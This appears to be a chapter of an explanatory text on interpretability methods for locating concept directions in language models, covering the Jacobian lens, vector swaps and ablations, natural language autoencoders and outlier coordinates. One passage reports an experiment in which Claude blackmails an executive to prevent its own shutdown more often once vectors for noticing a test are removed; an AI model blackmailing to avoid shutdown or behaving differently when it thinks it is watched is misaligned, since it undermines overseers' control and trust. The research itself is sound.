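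The model must identify the animal as a spider before it can compute that it has eight legs, so the logit lens probably misses the spider for several layers. Later layers add information to the stream and also change how the stream represents it, as Lombardo and colleagues found when the unembedding could decode early activations only after translation. If the model represents "birthday" along one direction at layer 12 and another at layer 30, the unembedding's row for "birthday" matches only the layer 30 direction.

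### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do to a small change in an activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain shares a small amount of information among many separate processes, but the method doesn't depend on that comparison.

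Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the activation at one layer and position, and lets the model continue. The final activation changes at that position and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions too. For a small enough δ, the change is linear:

change in final activation ≈ D δ

*D* is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount by which coordinate *i* of the final activation rises for each unit added to coordinate *j* of the earlier one. If *u* is the unembedding's row for " birthday", then, leaving out the final rescaling:

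change in the score of " birthday" ≈ u · (D δ) = (u D) · δ

The product *uD* is thus a direction at the earlier layer, the one along which a small step most raises the later score of " birthday". But *D* is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and over every position *t* and every position *t′* from *t* onward:

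J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

birthday direction = u J

The logit lens is the special case in which *J* is the identity matrix. Each layer adds its result to the stream, so the derivative at a single position is the identity plus the effect of the later layers. The logit lens leaves out that effect, an approximation that is nearly right just before the output and gets less accurate at earlier layers.

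Averaging across prompts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one prompt. In an invented example with two coordinates, the first stands for "birthday", the second stands for "party", and the unembedding's row for " birthday" is (1, 2). Increasing the "party" coordinate makes " birthday" more likely in prompt A, an invitation that hasn't yet named the occasion, but less likely in prompt B, which is about a wedding.

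| | First row of the matrix | Second row | (1, 2) times the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Prompt B | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (3, −2) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

For prompt A, the product is 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (3, 2). Using this prompt alone would give a direction that mixes birthdays with parties. Averaging cancels the effect of "party" and gives the direction (1, 0), which stands for birthdays alone. The logit lens would use (1, 2) at this layer, which would give a party without a birthday, (0, 1), a score of 2 and a birthday without a party, (1, 0), a score of only 1. The J-lens gives them scores of 0 and 3, respectively.

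Including later positions in the average also matters, because a direction can make a word available for later use without affecting the next token. For example, at the full stop after "She blew out thirty candles", the next token is unlikely to be " birthday", but the word may well appear two sentences later.

Computing the whole of *J* gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, but it takes one backward pass, the procedure that calculates derivatives, for each coordinate and each prompt. Someone who wants only the direction for " birthday" can propagate *u* backwards instead, which takes one pass per prompt. This works because averaging *uD* gives the same result as multiplying *u* by the average of *D*. A few prompts may be enough. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens computed from 10 prompts already did better than the logit lens, and increasing the number to 1,000 improved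 it modestly. Neuronpedia offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

### Which lens finds the hidden step

On the spider prompt, the J-lens in *J-Space* finds "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before "spider" appears in the logit lens. At layer 25, the J-lens's list of words shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

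Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison more systematically on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a specific word that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The sets covered two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhymes, translation, typing errors and word association. They checked how high each lens ranked the hidden word. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and word association, and large on the rest.

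The tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, came last in the tests. On a prompt that requires the intermediate step "Mars" to reach the answer "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens listed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward. The difference comes from how the tuned lens is trained. If activations about birthdays usually lead to " cake", a map trained to predict the output will learn to turn "birthday" into " cake". The Jacobian measures only how a small change to the activation would affect the output, so it picks up fewer of these associations.

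The logit lens is still a reasonable shortcut near the output. In Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' vectors for the same token were almost at right angles in the first third of the layers. Their average cosine rose to about 0.7 by 58% of the way through, and to nearly 1 at the end. The logit lens began to show useful intermediate words around 62% of the way through, which would be layer 20 of a 32-layer model if the proportions carry over.

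### Swapping one word for another

A word on a list may be a by-product that the model never uses. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one J-lens vector for another inside the activations. They first write the activation as a sum:

h = a × v_spider + b × v_ant + rest

The amounts *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the activation, which accounts for any overlap between the two vectors. The swap exchanges *a* and *b* and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Applying it at every position in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors succeeded less often on all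 three models.

The model evidently uses "spider" before it has computed "8". Gurnee and colleagues compared the layers at which they could swap the intermediate word with those at which they could swap the answer directly, and swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier. This is evidence against an explanation with no intermediate step, in which the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8" and swapping in "ant" also swaps in some "6". If that overlap were responsible, both swaps should work at the same depth.

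A second experiment used the same swap on several questions. When the prompt contained "France", exchanging the vectors for France and China changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers to match China. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in only 76, rising to 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word's vector had a low cosine similarity with the activation before the swap. This is a reason to check that the " birthday" vector is strongly active in the text before swapping it for " wedding". Neuronpedia found that swaps easily overshoot in small models, and got the desired result by applying them at fewer layers.

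### What the model does without these vectors

Removing J-lens vectors affects some abilities far more than others. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active vectors and removed the activation's component along each, skipping the vectors for tokens the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, and finding an answer in a passage.

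A model can use a concept's vector for one task and not for another. In eight passages that never named their own language, the researchers swapped the vector for that language with the vector for another. When they changed the vector from Spanish to French, Sonnet 4.5 said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Changing " birthday" to " wedding" might likewise change the model's answer to "What are they celebrating?" while it still continues the story with candles and a cake.

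Line lengths gave a similar result. Swapping the number vectors changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked how many characters a line contained, but did not move the line break when it had to continue the text at the same width. This resembles the earlier puzzling result with line breaks in Pythia-70m.

The effect of removing a concept's vector also depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 sentences that each implied a concept without naming it, such as one that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model either to name the concept or to name something else of the same kind. Removing the concept's vector from layers 75% to 92% of the way through the model made it less likely to write the concept's name in either task. Removing the vector from layers 38% to 54% of the way through barely changed how likely the model was to name the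 concept when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when asked for something else. A researcher who removed a birthday vector only at the earlier layers, and tested the effect only by asking what the occasion was, might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the vector.

### The word "birthday" and texts about birthdays

A J-lens vector and a difference of means could each be called the birthday direction. The J-lens vector is the direction that would make the model more likely to write " birthday", now or later, while the difference of means reflects whatever sets the birthday texts apart from the comparison texts.

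To measure how much the two kinds of vector have in common, Gurnee and colleagues computed concept vectors from "Tell me about" prompts, as in the broad comparison described earlier, and approximated each one as closely as they could with a combination of 16 J-lens vectors. The combination typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25. The J-lens vector for the concept's own name was among the vectors available, so on its own it could hardly be closer to the concept vector than the combination was.

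This small part nevertheless accounted for most of the vector's effect when the model had to name or use the concept. The table compares swaps along J-lens vectors with swaps along the two parts of a vector made from averages. In the first test, the model had to pick an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item reached the top five predictions. In the second, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap succeeded if the answer changed to match it. The averages for the second test came from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways.

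| Swap along | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part made of J-lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

Even the 28% depended mostly on the J-lens vectors. It fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the concept's J-lens components at their original values, so that later layers couldn't put the new concept back into them. They conclude that the model reports and reasons about a concept through these vectors. The tests are somewhat biased toward that conclusion, since naming an item is close to what the J-lens measures by construction. The two-step questions are better evidence because the swapped word is not the answer to them.

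Scores for the two kinds of direction can also change independently. In another test, the model read JavaScript code with the instruction to imagine that it was Python. The J-lens score for "python" rose by several standard deviations. The score for a difference of means for real Python code, with its J-lens part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value, whereas real Python code moved it by three to six standard deviations. The reverse happened with verb tense, where a sentence in the past tense moved the difference-of-means score by six standard deviations but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

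A story about a fortieth birthday could therefore score high on a difference of means but low on the J-lens vector at positions where the context doesn't prompt the word "birthday". If the model is told to think about birthdays while copying out a tax form, its activations could score low on the difference of means and high on the J-lens vector. The difference of means is the more natural choice for finding birthday texts in a collection, while the J-lens vector is the better starting point for checking whether the model has inferred a birthday and is using it to answer a question.

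The gap narrows if the texts are chosen by their next word instead of their topic. To handle words that have no token of their own, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that stop just before each of about 12,700 words. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of its passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for the covariance. The result, which they call the template lens, is essentially the linear-probe formula Σ⁻¹d from the earlier section. If the data are normally distributed, this equals the average derivative of the word's probability, by Stein's lemma, which is close to what the J-lens computes. So the same formula should give different directions for passages that end just before "birthday" and for stories about birthdays.

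### Limits and objections

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens in the vocabulary, so it has none for a phrase such as "turning forty". In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the concept "blackmail" shows up only as its first token, "black". On 126 questions whose hidden word was one to four tokens long, the J-lens found longer words much less often, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. But the template lens has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer, and it needs a few hundred passages for each word.

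In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens lists are mostly noise. The vectors there occupy only a small part of the space, so the directions for " birthday" and for unrelated words are hard to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early activations lack this kind of content or the average derivative fails to capture it. Results from a later version of the method, the J++ lens, suggest that noise in the derivatives is at least part of the problem in general. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) build this lens by sorting the activations at each layer into clusters, computing a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combining the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor lists. The J++ lens found intermediate words more reliably than the original, and it gives a birthday direction in the same way because it is still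 one matrix per layer.

There are also more J-lens vectors than coordinates, so an activation has no unique breakdown into words. In the earlier triangle of birthday, invoice and volcano, the three directions add up to zero, so one unit of birthday is the same vector as two units of birthday plus one of invoice and one of volcano. Gurnee and colleagues choose among breakdowns by allowing only positive amounts and preferring few vectors, usually no more than 25. This rules out the three-word answer in the triangle, but related words remain a problem. In an arithmetic example, the procedure selected "twent", "26" and "29" at layers where the model was still arriving at 21. For a text about a birthday, it could similarly assign some of the concept's strength to " anniversary" or " birthdays", and the amount assigned to " birthday" would then understate how strongly the concept is present.

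A more general objection is that a model's concepts need not match its vocabulary one to one. On this view, the J-lens vector for " birthday" is a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses. The noise matters more for intervening than for reading, because removing an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept behind, and pushing harder to compensate also adds more of the error. Gurnee and colleagues largely accept this, calling the lens an approximation, and some of their results point to better directions. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Near the start of this range, they amplify the sparse-autoencoder features with the most sharply peaked word lists even more. The Gemma 2 9B birthday feature looks like a candidate of this kind. Computing its cosine with the J-lens vector for " birthday" at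 the same layer would be a quick check on both.

Steering with a J-lens vector is also hard to interpret because the vector makes " birthday" more likely by construction. Once the model has written the word, it may mention cake and candles because of the word rather than the altered activations. The same doubt applies to an experiment in the paper where Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The removal may only have kept the model from writing those words, and their absence may have changed the reasoning that followed. The original runs are some evidence against this. In about 52 of them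 the model never wrote that the scenario was a test, yet none included blackmail, while about four would be expected at a rate of 13 in 180. Blocking " birthday" from the output while steering would help separate the two effects.

No one has established how often a J-lens list is misleading. A reader who sees "fake" or "birthday" among 25 tokens can easily invent an explanation for why it is there. Gurnee and colleagues report that some lists make no sense to them, but they don't measure how many. The lens is therefore better for suggesting what a model may be representing than for confirming it.

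### Words inside a neuron, sentences from an activation

Output words can also help to take apart a model's weights. A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, by an amount that depends on the input. One neuron's vector may promote birthday words along with several unrelated groups. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, present a method called ROTATE that looks for these groups without running the model on any text. It rotates the neuron's vector *w* into a new vector *v* and minimises:

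loss = −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

The kurtosis is high when *v* strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. The cosine keeps *v* close to the original neuron, since otherwise the search could return any direction with high kurtosis. After each search, the method hides the tokens it has just found and starts again, up to 50 times.

To test ROTATE's directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the neuron it came from was significantly more active on the fitting texts. In 100 random neurons from each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 46 to 71% of ROTATE's directions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33 to 49% of sparse-autoencoder features matched to the same neurons and 17 to 25% for a random baseline. A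 birthday direction from ROTATE would show what one neuron contributes, but the model's full representation of birthdays probably draws on many neurons.

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences instead of a list of words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into a text description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. A description could therefore combine concepts that the J-lens can only list, for example by saying that the grandmother's birthday was yesterday and the speaker forgot it. The second copy could also give a candidate direction for "birthday", calculated as its output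 for a description of a birthday minus its output for the same description with a wedding instead.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the two copies can come to rely on invented details that help rebuild the activation. A comparison by Gurnee and colleagues shows how hard such errors are to detect. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. According to the natural language autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, but the J-lens showed nothing Russian before the word "vodka". Either tool could be wrong, since the J-lens misses much of what an activation contains and the autoencoder can produce false details.

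Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's written reasoning may therefore reveal less of its thinking, and Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect the activations directly.

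## Whether a single coordinate can stand for a concept

The methods so far return directions that can mix every coordinate of an activation. The architecture gives no reason to expect the simpler case, in which a single coordinate, such as number 288 of GPT-2 small's 768, rises whenever a text concerns a birthday. Training does make some coordinates special, but the best-understood cases have little to do with concepts like birthday.

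### Rotating a model without changing its output

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that all of a transformer's activations can be rotated and its weights adjusted so that its outputs stay exactly the same. Let *Q* be a rotation matrix, which turns every vector but preserves lengths and angles, and let Qᵀ be the matrix that undoes it. The procedure has three steps.

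1. Fold in the gains. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the activation by its length (up to a constant) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The layer's first matrix then multiplies the result. Multiplying each column of that matrix by the matching gain has the same effect, so the gains themselves can all become 1.
2. Rotate everything that enters the stream. This means multiplying the token vectors, and the output of every layer, by *Q*. All the terms in the sum turn together, so each activation *h* becomes Qh.
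3. Undo the rotation in everything that reads the stream. Each reading matrix *R*, including the unembedding, becomes RQᵀ.

A layer in the new model then receives exactly what it received before:

(R Qᵀ)(Q h) = R h

Dividing by the length is not a problem, because *h* and Qh have the same length. GPT-2 and other older models also subtract the coordinates' average from each coordinate. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction with equal weight on every coordinate. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

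The invented activation (2, 1) from earlier shows what happens to the coordinates. Suppose the gains are also (2, 1) and a later layer reads birthday with the weights (0.3, 0.8). Multiplying the weights by the gains gives (0.6, 0.8), the same birthday direction as before. A 45-degree turn moves any point (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2). The table leaves out the division by length.

| | Original model | After the turn |
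|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Birthday weights | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99) |
| Birthday reading | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | −0.1 + 2.1 = 2.0 |

In the original model, the concept "birthday" depends on both coordinates. After the rotation, the second coordinate alone represents it almost exactly. A researcher might therefore find a birthday coordinate in the rotated model but not in the original, even though the two models assign the same probabilities to every text.

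Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate activations onto their principal components and delete the smallest ones, which removes up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large values, so that a model can run with 4 bits per number. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters. The model's prediction error changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

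The argument applies only to the residual stream. Inside a feed-forward layer, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation changes the result. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). There is therefore more reason to expect a single neuron to stand for a concept than a single coordinate of the stream.

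### How training singles out coordinates

The rotation argument shows that coordinates need not mean anything, but training might still give some of them a special role. The first sign of this was the discovery of outlier coordinates, which in large transformers can reach 20 times the size of any other coordinate. If training set a model's directions without regard to the coordinates, a large feature would normally spread over all of them.

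Elhage and colleagues found outliers in their 200-million-parameter model too. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in about 131,000 tokens. They also measured the kurtosis across the coordinates of each activation, which should be about 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

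Elhage and colleagues found that the outliers did not depend on having a separate gain for each coordinate, which lets the model turn individual coordinates up or down more easily than other directions. A model trained with a single gain for all coordinates, and without subtracting the average, had outliers at least as extreme. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for their calculations. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so the model does not need special coordinates to perform well.

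This left Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, if two weights have gradients 4 and 1, Adam's first step changes both equally, in proportion (1, 1). If the coordinates are first rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.12 and 3.54. Adam's step is again in proportion (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this is (1.41, 0), which changes only the first weight. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases, because its steps are proportional to the gradients.

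*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but rotated the gradients before Adam computed its running averages, which effectively removed the outliers. The effect also appears in a larger model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, that lacks the usual outliers.

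Adam may help explain why large values line up with coordinates, but it is less able to explain why they exist. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the outliers arise because the stream serves too many purposes, by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The same kind of outlier formed in the new channel, always at the first token and in a fixed coordinate. This suggests that the large values do something useful. A rotated optimiser could preserve that function but spread it over many coordinates, where a measure such as kurtosis would not detect it.

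### What the special coordinates contain

The most extreme outliers carry almost no information about the text, so they are of little use for distinguishing a birthday card from a tax form. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that they are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical value, occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the whole activation at that position keeps nearly the same direction across different texts and tasks.

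Other special coordinates do carry information, most clearly about how common a token is. In GPT-2 small's token table, coordinate 138 tends to be higher for tokens that have short vectors or come early in the vocabulary list, both signs of a common token. The gains also amplify this coordinate before many of the feed-forward layers. The researcher who noticed this in 2021 guessed that the coordinate holds the model's starting estimate of each token's probability, before any context. But the length of the token vector or the main direction of the whole table might hold this information instead. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) makes a similar connection for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

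A later experiment with a model the size of GPT-2 small shows how one coordinate can take on such a role. The token " the" made up 3.4% of the training text, and the most extreme value in its random starting vector was −3.72, in coordinate 275. Because " the" is common, this shifted the coordinate's average over the whole text. The first training step lowered the coordinate in the output vectors of tokens that often follow " the", which are mostly common tokens, and raised it for most others. On the second step, the feed-forward layers pushed the coordinate further down for 98% of inputs, which strengthened the pattern, and the cycle continued.

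After 600 steps, an activation pointing entirely along coordinate 275 made the model predict roughly the overall frequency of each token, but the direction that best matched those frequencies took about half its weight from coordinate 275 and a quarter each from coordinates 360 and 573. In a toy version, plain gradient descent also concentrated the frequency information in one coordinate if that coordinate started out unusually large, so Adam is probably not the only cause. With a different random start, the coordinate would presumably have been different.

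Frequency helps with nearly every prediction, and this feedback loop depended on a pattern that affected nearly every token. Birthdays come up far too rarely to drive such a loop strongly.

### A small advantage across twelve models

Special coordinates could still be common among less extreme cases. In the broadest test so far, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues studied 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. For each linguistic feature, they used one set of texts to find the single coordinate that correlated most strongly with the feature, then measured the correlation on new texts. They repeated this after randomly rotating the activations, which should make no difference if coordinates are arbitrary.

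| Feature | Advantage over random rotations (correlation) | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how strongly a word evokes each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional character | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

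The original coordinates did better on every kind of feature, but only slightly. Coordinates were also slightly similar across models. Matching each coordinate in one model to its best counterpart in another gave an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. Most of this gap comes from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the gap averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, and grew most late in training.

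De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best aligned the coordinates with the features. The rotated coordinates matched the features much better than the original ones did, for every model and every kind of feature. One shared rotation worked about as well for all 16 feature tasks as a separate rotation for each, so the features don't need the same coordinates. The original coordinates do slightly better than chance, but the models evidently store most of this information along directions that combine many coordinates.

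An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found coordinates of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions. It compared automatic labels for the two, mainly in two small Pythia models, and a labelling test could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the table. In one example, the paper examined the coordinate that responded most strongly to an apostrophe. Apostrophes accounted for many of its highest values, but other tokens dominated its middle and lower values. A sparse-autoencoder feature for the same layer was active almost only on apostrophes.

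### The coordinate weights of GPT-2's birthday feature

Neuronpedia lists the three largest weights of the birthday feature at layer 8 of GPT-2 small as 0.12 on coordinate 288, 0.12 on coordinate 132 and 0.10 on coordinate 541. The first two each account for 0.6% of the feature's total absolute weight.

Chance would produce about the same values as these. The weights of a random unit vector with 768 coordinates roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.036, which is also the typical size of the cosine between two random directions. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, or 0.12. All the weights on Neuronpedia's list are positive. If the list leaves out negative weights, the fair comparison is with the largest positive weight, which is typically about 0.11. Either way, the birthday direction is no more closely tied to coordinate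 288 than a random direction is to its own largest coordinate.

Coordinate 288 would also be a poor birthday detector. As estimated earlier, fifty other concepts produce noise of about 0.25. A birthday of strength 1 raises the projection on the birthday direction by 1, four times the noise, but raises coordinate 288 by only 0.12, about half the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is above 0.99 for the direction and about 0.63 for the coordinate.

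A direction can be closely tied to one coordinate without having a clear meaning, as another layer-8 feature on Neuronpedia shows. Its weight on coordinate 87 is 0.47, which is 13 standard deviations from zero and far beyond chance. But the feature is active on 23% of tokens in ordinary web text, so its automatic label, "Python code snippets and URLs", can hardly be right. The output tokens it promotes most include "etheless", " Cooke", "treated" and "issued", none by more than 0.23. The feature comes from a dictionary with only 768 entries, far fewer than the birthday feature's, so it may have to cover much more.

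### Counting the coordinates in a direction

The largest weight says little about the other 767. The participation ratio uses all of them to estimate how many coordinates contribute to a direction *v*:

PR = (v₁² + v₂² + …)² / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + …)

If a single coordinate has all the weight, PR is 1. If all *n* coordinates have equal weight, PR is *n*. For a unit vector the top of the fraction is 1, so only the fourth powers matter. In a random direction, each weight is roughly a bell-curve draw with variance 1/*n*. The average fourth power of such a draw is three times the squared variance, or 3/*n*². Adding up *n* of these gives 3/*n*, so:

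PR ≈ 1 / (3/n) = n/3

A random direction in GPT-2 small therefore has a participation ratio of about 256. Its 95 or so largest weights contain half of its squared length, and keeping only the largest 250 or so gives a vector with a cosine of 0.9 to the original. The feature tied to coordinate 87 has a participation ratio of at most about 20, because that coordinate alone adds 0.47⁴, or 0.049, to the denominator.

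Scherbakov and colleagues computed this ratio for their 1,036 concept directions and found a median in the hundreds at the middle layers of all three model families. A random direction would have a ratio of about 1,365 in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 coordinates, and about 1,195 in Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584. The typical concept direction is more concentrated than a random one but is still spread over hundreds of coordinates.

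That concentration can arise even if no concept has its own coordinate. In an otherwise random direction with 4,096 coordinates, one weight of 0.19 is enough to reduce the ratio from 1,365 to about 500, even though it accounts for less than 4% of the squared length. Outlier coordinates are a likely source of such weights. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable coordinate accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. An equal share among 4,096 coordinates would be 0.02%. A difference of means uses the raw activations, so a coordinate that varies this much can get a large weight for almost any concept. If the same coordinate has a large weight in the directions for honesty, warmth and birthdays, it doesn't stand for any of them.

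Comparing the ratio with and without the few most variable coordinates would show how much of the concentration they cause. Another useful check would be whether the largest weights fall on the same coordinates for unrelated concepts.

### Ranking coordinates by linguistic property

Some researchers do assign properties to individual coordinates. Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, generated 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of nine properties. For negation, one pair was "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". A control set paired unrelated sentences. They averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence in BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, another older model, and scored every coordinate:

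score = 0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

Here *p* comes from a statistical test of whether the coordinate shifts consistently between the two sentences in a pair. *M* measures how much information the coordinate's value gives about which sentence it came from. *R* is the size of the coordinate's weight in a logistic regression that repeatedly discards the least useful coordinates until 20 remain. Discarded coordinates have an *R* of zero. Karwa and Singh rescaled each part to run from 0 to 1.

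In BERT, coordinate 180 scored 1.0 for definiteness ("the bird" or "a bird"), coordinate 544 scored 0.9987 for negation, and coordinate 431 scored 0.9977 for polarity ("passed" or "failed"). The highest score in the control set was 0.3683. A classifier usually needed fewer than 12 of the highest-ranked coordinates to reach 95% of the accuracy it had with all 768. It needed 4 for factuality ("is red" or "could be red"), but 19 for intensifiers ("easy" or "surprisingly easy") and 25 for definiteness.

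If the rescaling was done separately for each property, as the results suggest, a score of 1.0 means only that coordinate 180 ranked first on all three measures. The control set supports this reading. Its *p* was the same for every coordinate, which leaves at most 0.4 for the other two parts, and its best coordinate scored 0.3683 of that. Another reason for caution is that the top coordinate for synonyms scored 0.8751, even though the order of the sentences in those pairs was arbitrary and there should therefore have been little to find.

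The coordinates ranked highest for one property also carry information about others. With all 768 coordinates, the classifier identified definiteness (the choice between "the" and "a") with 94.5% accuracy. With only the 25 coordinates ranked highest for intensifiers, it reached 84.25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, the top coordinates for negation identified polarity with 89.5% accuracy. Negation and polarity are related in meaning, but intensifiers such as "surprisingly" have little to do with definiteness.

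Good accuracy from a few coordinates also doesn't show that those coordinates are special. In a random unit-length direction with 768 coordinates, the 12 largest weights have a combined length of about 0.33. If two groups of sentences differ by ten standard deviations along such a direction, and the noise is independent and equal in every coordinate, those 12 coordinates separate the groups by 3.3 standard deviations, which is enough for about 95% accuracy. Sentence pairs that differ by one fixed word such as "not" may well be this easy to separate. We can't tell how much of the result comes from BERT's own coordinates without a comparison to rotated activations.

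Karwa and Singh leave ablation to future work, so their experiments don't show whether the models use these coordinates. For now, a highly ranked coordinate helps predict a property in sentences like the ones they tested.

### Testing a candidate birthday coordinate

A test of whether a single coordinate stands for "birthday" can use both random rotations and ablation. It needs matched texts with and without birthdays, and it should exclude the first token, where the most extreme outliers tend to occur.

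1. Rank the coordinates by how strongly each one correlates with the birthday label on half of the texts. Record how well the top coordinate, and the top ten together, detect birthdays in the other half.
2. Rotate all the activations at random, rank the new coordinates on the first half, and score them on the second. Repeat this with 99 different rotations. If the original coordinates are arbitrary, they have only a 1 in 100 chance of beating all 99.
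3. Compute a birthday direction from the first half and score it on the second. This shows how much a single coordinate misses.
4. Ablate the top ten original coordinates by setting each to its average value while the model runs. Measure how much worse the model's predictions become on birthday texts and on unrelated texts.
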